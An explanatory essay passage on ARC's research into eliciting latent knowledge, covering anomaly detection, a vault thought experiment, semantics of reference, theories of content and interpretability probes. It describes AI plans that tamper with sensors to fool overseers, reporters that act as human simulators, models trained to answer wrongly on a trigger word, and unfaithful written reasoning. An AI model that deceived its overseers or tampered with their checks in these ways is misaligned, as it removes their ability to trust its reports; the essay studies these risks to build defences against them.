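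ARC isn't sure that this will work, partly because it is unclear what a "correlation" between two sensors means in a single case. The choice of sensors would also matter. If the camera and the plate both send their data through one computer, the contents of that computer's memory are a later common cause than the diamond, and a thief who edits the memory might pass the test.

Special-casing could make the method flag every new case. Any new case has some property X that almost no training case had, such as a particular combination of live and dead cells. The argument "gliders sometimes travel from A to B" then splits into one argument about cases with X and another about cases without it. The second argument covers nearly all the training data but not the new case, so the method would flag the case.

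ARC hopes to block this through the structure of arguments. If an argument includes an unused assumption that X is false, perhaps it should still count as covering cases where X is true. Alternatively, researchers could start with a single explanation that doesn't mention X and change it only by dropping parts. They could also insist on the simplest argument, though ARC isn't pursuing that.

ARC has also considered a test for tampering that deletes part of an AI's plan and checks whether the cameras still match. If an AI plans to hack two cameras and we delete half of its plan, the cameras will show different things. If we delete half of an honest plan to protect the diamond, we may lose the diamond, but both cameras will show that it is gone. However, the test also flags an AI that honestly protects two cameras from a robber who is trying to hack them, because deleting half of that plan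 leaves one camera hacked.

### How far the work on explanations has got

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) divided its research about equally between defining heuristic arguments, finding them, and using them to detect anomalies. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the agenda that is mostly on hold. He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture.

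There has been more progress on predicting what a network does from its weights alone. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple layered networks, called multilayer perceptrons, with random weights. People usually estimate such a network's average output by running it on many random inputs. Wu and colleagues instead calculate how the activations in each layer are distributed. They start with the means and covariances, add higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, and carry all of these forward one layer at a time. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. They also proved that for a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions and a small enough target error, the method is faster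 than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width.

This estimate corresponds to the first argument in the glider example, which treated every cell as independent. It describes what to expect from a network with no special structure, and a random network contains nothing like a glider or a diamond. The next step would be to take a trained network that departs from this estimate and find the structure responsible. According to ARC's "no-coincidence principle", such a structure always exists. But Winer admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step.

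ARC has become more ambitious about what an explanation must cover. It used to allow some facts about a network's computation to go unexplained, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. In the critique *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher asked where that would stop. If the queen's value can be a brute fact, "the model tells the truth" might be one too. The danger in the vault example is that an explanation could take "the camera shows a diamond" as a brute fact and so never mention the diamond. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, and accepts unexplained regularities only in data from the outside world. In another reply, an ARC colleague named false alarms in anomaly detection among the objections that worried them most.

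Christiano came back to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its plan as two bets. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. In a footnote, he says he still believes that explanations will help people define goals in terms of the causes of what they observe, but that ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck.

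Other researchers have tried to detect anomalies without waiting for a theory of explanation. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested many detectors on language models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be good enough when little is at stake.

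### What the standard does with the five cases

By the time of the glider post, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had firmer views about what its approach would accept as a strawberry. With a threshold of 99.9999%, it expects the approach to reject a laboratory imitation, an atom-for-atom replica, and even a berry from a plant grown from a synthesised copy of a strawberry's genome. In each case, an explanation of almost all past strawberry observations needs nothing like the process that produced this one. A strawberry that a robot picks in a field should pass if ARC can solve the problem of unusual histories, but it would probably fail if the robot smashed it on the way and carefully rebuilt it.

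The post's author at first saw the verdict on the replica as a bug, but later came to think it was right. If you ask an AI to take you across town, you don't want it to kill you and create a perfect copy at your destination.

On this account, what "diamond" refers to depends on which pattern of observations we ask about. The owner has noticed that the stone on the pedestal looks the same from day to day, while jewellers have noticed that hardness, clarity and sparkle occur together in certain stones.

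| Case | Does the picture stay the same for the usual reason? | Does the object have a diamond's properties for the usual reason? |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | No | There is no object |
| The glass copy | No | No |
| The swap | No | Yes, if the second diamond came from a mine |
| The rebuild | From moment to moment, but not overall | Depends on how far back the reason goes |
| The mimic | No | No |

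The first column is the one Christiano discusses. Normally, the picture stays the same because light keeps bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. In the screen case, that light no longer reaches the monitor. In the other thefts, the arrangement doesn't remain stable, and the picture matches only because someone made or chose a replacement to match. Christiano says this holds even for a replica with every atom in the right place. This standard therefore distinguishes the swap from the normal case, where the descriptive standard produced a tie. It also rules out the mimic without relying on experts or on any test that people could run.

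In the rebuild, nearly all the atoms stay in place from one moment to the next, so the usual explanation accounts for each step. It doesn't account for the whole process, because the stone would have crumbled if nobody had put a new carbon atom into each gap. A reporter would flag the rebuild if it compared the first frame with the last, but not if it compared each frame only with the one before.

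The results in the second column depend on how far back the usual cause is traced. If it includes the way diamonds form underground, the first laboratory-grown diamond would have failed, just like the strawberry with the synthesised genome. If it stops at the latest common cause of hardness and sparkle, presumably the carbon lattice, both the laboratory stone and the rebuilt one pass. Stopping at the latest common cause doesn't help the replica strawberry in the same way, because its colour and flavour come from different chemicals, and the plant's ancestry normally brings those together.

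### Is it a diamond, or did it get there in the usual way?

Christiano suggests that if a robber does something that leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we could define that as not stealing the diamond. He adds that the semantics don't ultimately matter, because the real concern is whether people are safe. That is a reasonable attitude for someone choosing between plans. A "yes" under this standard rules out every theft in the table, but a "no" is much less informative because it could mean a theft, a harmless replacement or a clever defence.

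The standard also doesn't cover diamonds that nobody is observing. In ARC's version for strawberries, there is a strawberry on the plate if people make the usual observations and the usual cause explains them. If the power fails and the monitor goes dark, there is no picture to explain, though the diamond may still be on its pedestal. The standard doesn't identify the stone in the thief's bag as the missing diamond either. To report where the diamond is now, a reporter would have to find the cause itself in the predictor's model and be able to look for it in places without sensors.

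ARC has tried to isolate the referent as the latest common cause of the observations. Until that proposal works, we can use the standard only to check whether the observations came about in the usual way. That is most of what the owner of an heirloom diamond wants to know after a suspected break-in, but a jeweller certifying a stone of unknown origin also needs to know whether it is a diamond.

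## Whatever fills the role, or the thing that actually filled it

The vault's predictor can forecast many possible futures for each plan. In some of them, something other than the owner's stone fills the stone's current role by sitting on the pedestal, sparkling and producing the usual picture. When the owner asks whether the diamond will still be there on Friday, "the diamond" could mean whatever fills that role on Friday or the thing that fills it today. Philosophers separate these readings with a framework called two-dimensional semantics.

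### Two ways to consider a possible world

A possible world is a complete way things could be, and a word's intension is a function that takes a possible world and returns what the word applies to there. "The greatest tennis player of all time" picks out different people in different worlds, while "Roger Federer" picks out the same man in all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* explains that the word "I" requires two worlds instead of one. The first determines who is speaking. If Hillary Clinton says "I could have been president", "I" refers to Clinton, and if John McCain says it, to McCain. The second is the world in which that person might have been president.

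Frank Jackson and David Chalmers argue that words for kinds also need two rules for what they refer to in a possible world. Suppose that in one world the hard, clear stones that people mine and wear are carbon crystals, and in another they are a different substance, Q, that looks and behaves the same. If we found out that the stones in our own shops had been Q all along, we would conclude that diamonds are Q. But if our stones are carbon and we merely imagine that miners had dug up Q instead, we are imagining a world where the stones only resemble diamonds.

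| | What "diamond" picks out in the carbon world | What "diamond" picks out in the Q world |
|---|---|---|
| If the carbon world is actual | Carbon crystals | Carbon crystals, if there are any |
| If the Q world is actual | Q, if there is any | Q |

A concept's primary intension gives what it picks out in each world if that world turns out to be actual. In the table, it is the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The secondary intension gives what the concept picks out in each world, given what is actual here, so for us it is the top row. Jackson calls them the A-intension (for "actual") and the C-intension (for "counterfactual").

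In symbols, let k(w) be the kind of thing that plays the diamond role in world w, and let D(w, v) be what "diamond" picks out in world v if w is actual:

D(w, v) = everything in v that is of kind k(w)

The primary intension is D(w, w), and the secondary intension is D(@, v), where @ is the actual world. A phrase like "hard, clear stone" applies to carbon in one world and Q in the other, whichever is actual, so both rows of the table would be the same and the two intensions would never differ.

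### Two readings of a forecast

To apply this to the predictor, we let t be the world of the training data and f a future it forecasts. On the role reading, the reporter treats f as the actual world, as seen on the day in question, and looks for things of kind k(f). On the actual-referent reading, it computes k(t) once and looks for things of that kind in every future. The same two readings apply to an individual stone, with "thing" in place of "kind".

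The role reading's answers depend on how demanding the role is. The table gives three answers to "Is the owner's diamond on the pedestal?"

| Case | Role: gives the usual picture | Role: passes every test people can run | The stone that was there in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen | Yes, if "on the pedestal" also means what the camera shows | No | No |
| The glass copy | Yes | No | No |
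| The swap | Yes | Yes | No |
| The rebuild | Yes | Yes | Depends on what a stone can survive |
| The mimic | Yes | Yes | No |

If the owner asks only whether *a* diamond is there, the answer under the actual-referent reading is also "yes" in the swap and the rebuild, but it is still "no" for the mimic.

The actual-referent reading is safer when someone has arranged the future to look right. On the role reading, a plan can score well by filling the role with something else. A more demanding role makes this harder, but the mimic shows that it is still possible. The actual-referent reading depends on which stone was on the pedestal during training, and nothing that happens on Friday can change that.

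But the actual-referent reading inherits any mistake in the training world. If a thief had already left a glass copy before the first recording, the reporter would track the glass. The reading also gives the wrong answer for words that people use to mean whoever fills a role. An owner who asks whether the guard is at the door wants to know about whoever is on duty, not the man who held the job during training and has since retired. A translator would need to choose between the readings word by word, and for "guard" it would need a definition of the role that excludes a thief in uniform.

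The predictor may also be unsure what the training world was like. Suppose it gives a 99% chance that the stones people called diamonds were carbon and a 1% chance that they were Q. In one future, a thief replaces the owner's stone with one that is certainly Q. Since Q is hard and clear, the probability that a diamond is on the pedestal is 100% under the role reading. Under the actual-referent reading it is 1%, the chance that "diamond" meant Q all along. The reporter should use a different row of the matrix for each hypothesis about the past, but keep to that row in every future that might follow.

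### The case for primary intensions

If you ask someone to pass the salt, they know not to pass the sugar. Jackson explains this by supposing that speakers share an implicit template for what a word applies to, whichever world turns out to be actual. They may not be able to state the template, just as people can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule. Linguists reconstruct a grammar from such judgements, and Jackson thinks we can reconstruct the role of "water" or "diamond" by asking speakers about enough hypothetical cases.

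The template could even be causal, as in causal descriptivism. Jackson suggests that causal theorists of reference arrived at their theories by consulting judgements of this sort, so he doesn't see those theories as a threat to primary intensions.

Chalmers wants to explain how a true identity statement can be informative. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for the evening star and the morning star, both of which are Venus. The names have the same secondary intension, since each picks out Venus in every world. Their primary intensions differ, because the brightest star in the evening might have turned out not to be the brightest in the morning.

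To find a sentence's primary intension, Chalmers takes a complete description W of how the actual world might be, and asks whether someone could coherently accept W and reject the sentence. If not, the sentence is true at W. He contrasts this with a "contextualist" method, in which we imagine a speaker inside the world W describes and ask what that speaker's words refer to. The contextualist method gives no result for a world that contains only a giant lump of salt, because nobody there is speaking. With Chalmers's method, we can say that "language exists" is false in that world.

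In a future where a thief has persuaded everyone to call cut glass "diamond", the contextualist method would conclude that the glass copy in the vault is a diamond. Chalmers's method uses the word as we understand it now, so changing how people talk doesn't help the thief. Each description also has a centre, a person and a time from which to consider it. If the centre is the owner today, and "diamond" means the kind that explains why the stones around here sparkle, then a mimic that arrives on Friday isn't a diamond. Someone who accepts primary intensions can therefore reject the mimic by keeping the centre fixed. The role reading goes wrong when the reporter moves the centre to Friday.

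Chalmers also argues that an ideal reasoner could work out every other truth from a sufficiently full description. The description would include all the microphysical facts, all conscious experiences, the fact that nothing else exists, and the reasoner's location. If the reasoner needed more evidence, we could add it. Translation could work the same way, with the machine's model supplying the description and the person's grasp of "diamond" determining what counts as diamond, but only if that grasp is enough to settle the question.

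### What people say about water and gold

Jackson takes the wide acceptance of Putnam's Twin Earth judgement as evidence that speakers share a template. Experiments have weakened that evidence. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, recruited 600 people online and gave each of them a story about water, gold or tigers. One water story was a version of Twin Earth. Participants could say that the liquid is water, that it is not, or that there is a sense in which it is water and a deeper sense in which it is not. These are the answers of those who passed two comprehension questions:

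| Story | Two senses | Belongs to the kind | Does not belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tigers | 42% | 21% | 37% |

Other participants read about things that differed in appearance as well as in structure, and 69% to 81% of them said the thing did not belong. Only 391 of the 600 participants passed both comprehension questions, but appearance still had a significant effect when Tobia and colleagues included those who failed.

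In a second version, 182 people rated the two halves of the "two senses" answer separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). When the appearance was familiar, the average rating was 4.73 for "there's a sense in which it is" and 4.39 for "there's a sense in which it isn't", both slightly above the midpoint of 4.

The answers also changed with the setting. Another 456 people each rated a single statement, such as "The liquid from Twin Earth is water". They agreed more when the issue was a town's rule about unapproved home pools than when it was a university's rule about supplies for a science test. The same thing happened with genetically modified salmon, both in an online sample of 150 and among 193 graduate students, most of them at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford or Yale. So the effect isn't just due to carelessness or lack of education.

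Tobia and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that people have two criteria for "water", one for appearance and one for deep structure. But they admit that participants may have meant that the liquid is water only loosely, not literally, or that it is a borderline case, like a man of 5 feet 11, who is tall in a sense. *Reports from Twin Earth*, by Haukioja, Mons Nyquist and Jussi Jylkkä, supports something closer to the borderline view. They also found that appearance and underlying nature both count, but that judgements vary by degree with how similar a new sample is to familiar ones.

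The stories may have encouraged the mixed answers, because in them the difference in structure was "immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification". That difference would matter to someone whose diamond had been stolen and replaced with a fake. None of the stories involved deception either, so the answers are little evidence of how people would classify something a thief had designed to pass as a diamond.

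### What people say about names

Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, gave stories like Kripke's about Gödel and Schmidt to 31 Western students at Rutgers University and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong, all in English. They asked whether a character named John is talking about the person who really discovered the theorem or the person who stole the manuscript when he says "Gödel". Each student answered two such questions and got a point for each answer that agreed with Kripke. The Western students averaged 1.13 points out of 2 and the Chinese students 0.63. The groups did not differ significantly on two other stories, in which nobody fits what people associate with the name.

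Later studies have produced inconsistent results. FORRT's *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one failed replication and one mixed result. In the mixed one, Islam and Baggio reproduced the original finding, but the people who rejected Kripke's answer did not respond as the descriptive theory predicts. In *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names*, van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues (2020) combined 13 studies with 4,691 participants in total. In Gödel stories that followed the original design, 55% of Westerners' answers and 36% of East Asians' agreed with Kripke. Other stories showed no cultural difference, and the results varied between studies for reasons that van Dongen and colleagues could not identify.

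Part of the variation may come from the wording. When researchers rephrased the question to clarify whose point of view it asked about, agreement with Kripke was 66% among Westerners and 39% among East Asians. *Definite Descriptions and the Alleged East-West Variation* points out that Chinese and Japanese have no articles, so studies in those languages used ambiguous noun phrases. Two experiments that controlled for this suggest that Japanese speakers' judgements may not differ from English speakers'. This ambiguity can't explain the 2004 result, because those students read everything in English.

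The disagreement within each group matters more to a translator than the difference between the groups. Even among Westerners, nearly half the answers contradicted a judgement that most philosophers of language consider obvious. If the split reflects how people use names, two owners of the same diamond could easily mean different things by "Grandmother's diamond".

### What a survey can settle

How much these results matter depends on what fixes reference. If a template that speakers share fixes it, as Jackson believes, surveys of their judgements are direct evidence, and the evidence is unfavourable. If causal history fixes it, most people could be wrong about what their own words refer to, just as the jeweller could be wrong about the mimic. But philosophers have defended the causal theory largely by appealing to judgements about cases, so its defenders can't simply ignore those judgements.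 In *Against Arguments from Reference*, Mallon, Machery and colleagues go further, arguing that the variation in judgements undermines philosophical arguments that start from a theory of reference.

*Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* recommends testing theories of reference against how people use words, instead of asking them what words refer to. That would avoid some of the trouble with ambiguous questions, but differences in use are also hard to interpret. In *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*, Cohnitz and Haukioja argue that it is far from clear what kind of variation would count against the view that external facts determine our kind concepts. For example, two people could both mean "whatever has the same structure as these samples" by "diamond" and still apply the word differently because they have seen different samples.

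Surveys can warn a reporter that people may use "diamond" in two senses, though they can't change the fact that the original stone was stolen. If many people think the mimic is a diamond in one sense but not in the other, a plain "yes" will mislead some of them. The reporter could instead say that the object looks and behaves like a diamond but isn't made of carbon, which would tell owners what they wanted to know whichever sense they had in mind.

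### If there is no stable template

Robert Stalnaker uses the same matrices but denies that the diagonal is part of a word's meaning. He takes the rows to show what the word would have meant in different circumstances. According to Schroeter's *Supplement to Two-Dimensional Semantics* (2021), Stalnaker holds that what we say and think depends partly on external facts that we can't discover just by reflecting.

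Scott Soames attacked several versions of the framework in his book *Reference and Description*, and Chalmers (2006) replied in *Scott Soames' Two-Dimensionalism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objections to Generalized 2D Semantics* lists Soames among the critics who make two complaints. One is that primary intensions misrepresent what people are talking about, because the owner is thinking about a particular stone, not whatever fits a role. Defenders reply that the secondary intension captures this. The other, which Stalnaker shares, is that primary intensions reflect each person's current understanding so closely that they can't stay the same when beliefs change or be shared by a whole community. Jackson concedes that people's criteria don't match perfectly but thinks they must be similar overall, or everyday coordination would fail.

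A translator doesn't need to know which intension counts as the meaning, since Chalmers allows that a word can have both intensions. The more worrying objection is that people may have no stable template. Some critics think we can explain people's judgements about cases better without one. Others hold that a word's referent depends on how people should refine their criteria once they know the facts, not on the criteria they start with. People may also judge an imagined case differently from how they would judge it if they faced it.

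Suppose the owner calls the mimic a diamond when the story is about jewellery but says it isn't one when the story is about chemistry. The role reading then has no single answer for futures that contain a mimic. A reporter trained on the owner's answers might only learn which descriptions get a "yes", and a reporter that can choose its descriptions could always choose one that does.

The actual-referent reading loses less. The role reading requires a verdict for every future the predictor can forecast, which is the whole diagonal of the matrix, while the actual-referent reading requires only one row. The owner has to identify the stone in an ordinary case, where people's judgements are steady, and the predictor's model of physics determines most of the rest, though unstable judgements still cause trouble in the rebuild.

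Stalnaker's own use of the matrix requires even less of the owner. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, O'Leary has just met a man called Lloyd, and knows of I. L. Humberstone only as the author of an article. Someone tells him, "Lloyd is I. L. Humberstone." If that is true, it is true in every possible world, so taken literally it rules nothing out. But O'Leary learns that the man in front of him wrote the article. The matrix for this conversation covers two possibilities, that he did and that he didn't. Similarly, the owner can learn that nobody has swapped the stone when a reporter says "the stone on the pedestal is Grandmother's diamond". The owner only has to understand the difference between a swap and no swap, and doesn't need a settled opinion about mimics.

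## What a neural network's internal variables represent

Even if we know what the owner means by "diamond", a reporter still has to find the part of the predictor that tracks the diamond itself. A node that is active whenever the camera is about to show a diamond might represent only the camera image. If so, "the diamond is there" mistranslates the node's activity, even when the sentence is true.

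According to Chalmers, most theories of mental content explain a state's content either by what the state carries information about or by how the system uses it. People who interpret neural networks take similar approaches when they check which inputs activate a unit, or change the unit's activity and observe the effect on the output.

### Carrying information

In 1981, the philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of content on information. In his strict sense, a signal carries the information that a diamond is present only if the probability of a diamond, given the signal, is 1. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a graded measure instead, the mutual information of two variables:

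I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value. H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y.

Suppose there are 1,000 training runs, a diamond is on the pedestal in half of them, and nobody tampers with the camera. The node carries 1 bit of information about the diamond and 1 bit about the picture, so we can't tell from these amounts which one it represents. Then suppose that thieves set up a screen in 250 of the 500 runs without a diamond. The node still matches the picture perfectly and carries 0.81 bits about it, but it carries only 0.31 bits about the diamond. If a node represents whatever it carries the most information about, this one represents the picture.

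Under Dretske's strict definition, the active node does not carry the information that a diamond is present, because a third of the time it is active for a recording. It does carry the information that there is a diamond or a recording of one. But if that is what the node represents, its activation by a recording is not an error. Anything that can set off a state becomes part of its content, so the state can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. According to the 1997 dissertation *Teleological Functionalism*, theories of this kind need a principled way to exclude the cases in which a state occurs in the wrong circumstances.

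Dretske himself proposed that a learning period fixes the content. While a teacher is correcting the learner, only diamonds set off the state, so it is an error if a recording sets it off later. Jerry Fodor objected that a recording would also have set it off during the learning period, if anyone had shown one. The same objection applies to the predictor if its training runs contained no recordings.

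For Yetman, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses that information to navigate. These conditions rule out correlations the system doesn't use, but the predictor's states could still represent the picture, since the picture is what it has to forecast. Yetman deliberately stays neutral on the parallel question of whether language models represent the world or only features of text.

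### Training as a kind of selection

Teleosemantics tries to explain error by appealing to functions. The theories surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* hold that what a state represents depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that use it. Most defenders identify a thing's function with what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive, so pumping is its function. A heart that stops pumping still has that function but fails to perform it. Similarly, a state whose function is to follow diamonds is wrong if it is active when there is no diamond.

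In *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, Godfrey-Smith (1998) counts this account of error as an advantage over rival theories. More controversially, the theory implies that a creature's history affects what its present thoughts are about. If a perfect copy of the predictor came together by chance, its nodes would have no functions and so, on this view, no content. That is easier to accept for a network than for a person, and researchers can at least record how they trained the network.

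Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of the network's errors. It keeps changes because of their effects, which is arguably all that a theory of functions requires, even though it doesn't select among competing networks.

Even in biology, it is often unclear what a state's function is. A frog snaps at flies, but also at other small, dark, moving things. Ruth Millikan holds that the frog's visual signal represents food, because the snapping only does the frog any good if it catches food. Karen Neander holds that the signal represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what the visual system has the function of responding to. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* gives this indeterminacy as the main objection to theories that base content on function. Nicholas Shea looks at the relations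 a system exploits in carrying out its tasks, such as a correlation with something or a map-like correspondence to it, and holds that correct representation explains successful behaviour. Yetman thinks this ties representation too closely to success, since someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost but still has a map of Toronto.

### A predictor that only has to forecast the camera

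The predictor's loss depends only on footage, so training never rewarded it for being right about a diamond when that made no difference to the picture. One possible conclusion is that every node's function concerns footage, and that the node in question represents "the camera will show a diamond". If so, the node is correct in the screen case, and a reporter that translates it as "a diamond is there" is wrong. Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion about language models, whose basic training task is to predict text. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) cites a 2026 argument by Ruyant that such models represent a class of appropriate linguistic productions and not the world.

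The function of a whole network doesn't settle the function of each part. Hearts spread because animals with better hearts left more offspring, but a heart's function is to pump blood. Similarly, a node might help forecast footage by tracking the stone in it. Whether it does depends on what happened in training.

Suppose the camera shows a diamond in 1,000 training runs, but in 20 of them the picture is a recording played on a screen that a thief installed. The recording stops after ten minutes and reveals an empty pedestal. Earlier footage in each run shows whether a screen was installed. A predictor with a single node for "diamond in the picture" can only give every run a 2% chance that the diamond will disappear, so its log loss is about 0.14 bits per run, or 141 bits in total. A predictor with one node for the stone and another for the recording can reduce that loss to nearly zero. Training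 therefore favours the second design, and it favours the stone node because that node tracks the stone and does not respond to the recording. On a teleosemantic account, this is good evidence that the node represents the stone.

If the recordings never stopped and never left any trace, the two designs would have the same loss, so the training data would not favour a stone node. What a node represents therefore depends on whether training included cases in which the stone and its picture eventually affected the footage differently.

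A node can also have the right content and still be wrong. Reynolds argues that a system can represent the world without having any current way to detect and correct a new mistake. If a thief takes the diamond without leaving a trace in the predictor's inputs, the node for the diamond stays active. A reporter that then outputs "the diamond is there" translates the predictor correctly but gives the owner a false answer.

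### ARC's signs that a model knows something

Christiano and colleagues came close to this view without relying on a theory of content. These are the signs they listed that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave:

- The question is plainly about something in the real world, Z, and people roughly understand how Z affects what they observe.
- The two answers are very different.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words. It would answer correctly where people can work out Z themselves, if doing so lowered its loss.
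- Which outputs get a low loss depends on Z.
- Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with Z, and that correlation causes the model to get a lower loss.
- In the case at hand, the model's output gets a much lower loss than it would if the other answer were the better one, and the same feature is responsible.

They don't claim that knowledge requires all of these, and they say they don't know how to test for them in an arbitrary case.

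The fifth sign is close to teleosemantics, with lower loss in place of survival. The stone node in the last example has it, because following the stone saved those 141 bits. But in a training set without tampering, the picture node has it too, since it correlates perfectly with the stone and lowers the loss. Only the word "robustly" then distinguishes the two nodes. The picture node stops correlating with the stone when someone sets up a screen, while the stone node still does, provided some evidence of the screen reaches the predictor.

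The last sign is missing when a recording is flawless, even if the predictor has a node for the thief's screen and used it. Such a recording shows exactly what the camera would have shown anyway, so the predictor's forecast would have been just as good with the diamond still in place. The sign is also missing for the mimic. Since the signs are not necessary conditions, its absence doesn't show that the predictor lacks the knowledge. But it does mean that the case for hidden knowledge from ARC's list is strongest when the tampering leaves some mark on the footage.

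### Testing for belief in language models

Most of the experiments on these questions use language models. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four standards for when a language model's internal state represents something like a belief. The state should be accurate on topics the model has had a chance to learn about. It should be coherent, so that it doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true. It should be uniform, so that the same kind of internal state marks truth on every topic. And the model should use it, so that changing the state changes what the model does.

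In the vault, a node that tracks what the owner believes could do well on the first three tests. The owner's beliefs are accurate in training, and they may be coherent and wide-ranging enough to pass. Only a carefully chosen test of use would show that the node tracks those beliefs rather than the diamond. Researchers could switch the node off and run the predictor on a case where a hand reaches for the pedestal. If it predicts that the hand will close on nothing, the node tracks the diamond. If it predicts that the hand will still find a diamond but the owner will call the police, the node tracks the owner's beliefs.

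Researchers usually look for such states by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from a network's activations. Chalmers describes an early case from 2021, in which Belinda Li and colleagues gave a network short texts about a miniature world, such as "The key is in the chest". Using probes, they could tell from the activations whether the chest contained the key.

In a better-known experiment from 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained probes to detect from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Their best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for a probe on a network with random weights. To test whether the network used this information, they edited the activations so that the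 probe classified a black piece as white, and the network's predicted moves then suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network's states represent the position and don't merely correlate with it. It is also encouraging for the vault, because the network was trained only to predict moves, yet it represented the board, which was a hidden cause of which moves were legal.

Othello is an easy case in one respect, because researchers always know the true position. Chalmers points out that training a probe requires this kind of ground truth, which is much harder to get in realistic settings. To imitate the harder situation, Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then used probes to look for the correct answers inside. By a standard measure of how well a classifier separates true from false,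 their best method recovered 89% of the gap between the models' truthful and untruthful contexts. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it recovered 75%. So a network can contain the right answer while it outputs the wrong one, and a probe can often find it. However, Mallen and colleagues had installed the errors themselves and knew which prompts would trigger them.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested earlier probes for truth and found that some failed on sentences as simple as the negations of those in the training data. Those probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the training sentences, rather than truth itself.

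Chalmers describes a similar problem with a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues. They located activity in the middle layers of a language model that seemed to matter most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". When they altered the layer responsible, the model answered "Rome" and even advised tourists to fly there. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce the Eiffel Tower. The edited state clearly passed a test of use, but someone who believed the tower was in Rome would make the connection in both directions. The state may be better described as linking one phrase to another.

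### Turning activations into sentences

A probe tests only for features that researchers chose in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find others. It re-encodes a network's activations using many more units, very few of which are active at once, in the hope that each unit will correspond to one recognisable feature. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained one with 34 million units on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with only around 100 active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, but the interpretations came from Claude itself. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively.

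The labels on such units need as much care as the label "diamond". Chalmers notes that the bridge unit also responds to some other bridges. Another unit is active when the model flatters its user. But a model can flatter without having a concept of flattery, so the unit may mark a habit instead of representing anything.

Newer methods describe a network's activations in whole sentences. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. The trained models could report information that fine-tuning had put into the other model, such as facts about an invented person, even when that model's input text didn't contain it. Their answers therefore did not come only from reconstructing the prompt.

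An activation oracle does the same job as a reporter, so training could turn it into a human simulator too. Christiano and colleagues expected the same problem for interpretability in general. People can find and check a familiar concept if it corresponds to a single neuron, but if it corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's activity, a tool can easily "make up" the structure that researchers hope to find. The sentence "the diamond is gone" would then sound equally plausible whether or not anything in the predictor represented the diamond.

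To be a correct translation, such a sentence should depend on a state that helped the predictor in training because it tracked the stone. Neither fluency nor agreement with people in ordinary cases is evidence of a correct translation. If researchers alter that state, both the sentence and the predictor's forecasts about the stone should change to match. Researchers should run this check on staged thefts as well as on ordinary days.

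A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what its internal variables represent, although it is convenient to use because it is already in English. Chalmers cites 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, who found that models often give false accounts of why they reached an answer. The written reasoning also probably leaves out much of what happens inside the model.

### Chalmers's thought log

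The log that Chalmers proposes has to record whole propositions and the system's attitudes to them. A list of active concepts is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system that represents "don't kill humans". A list of propositions is not enough either, because it would not show whether the system expects a war or has it as a goal. An entry might record that a chess program has the goal of winning and gives a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to f8. Anyone who doubts that machines have beliefs can read the log as a list of "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat has, since it represents the current temperature and has another temperature as its goal.

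The best objection to the log is that it presupposes a theory of what gives a state its content, and Chalmers admits that no complete theory exists. He reports a widespread view that neither information nor use is enough alone. Information, for example, works well for perception but less well for concepts such as democracy. He expects partial theories to be enough for some systems, which seems reasonable for chess programs, and he thinks work on AI will improve those theories.

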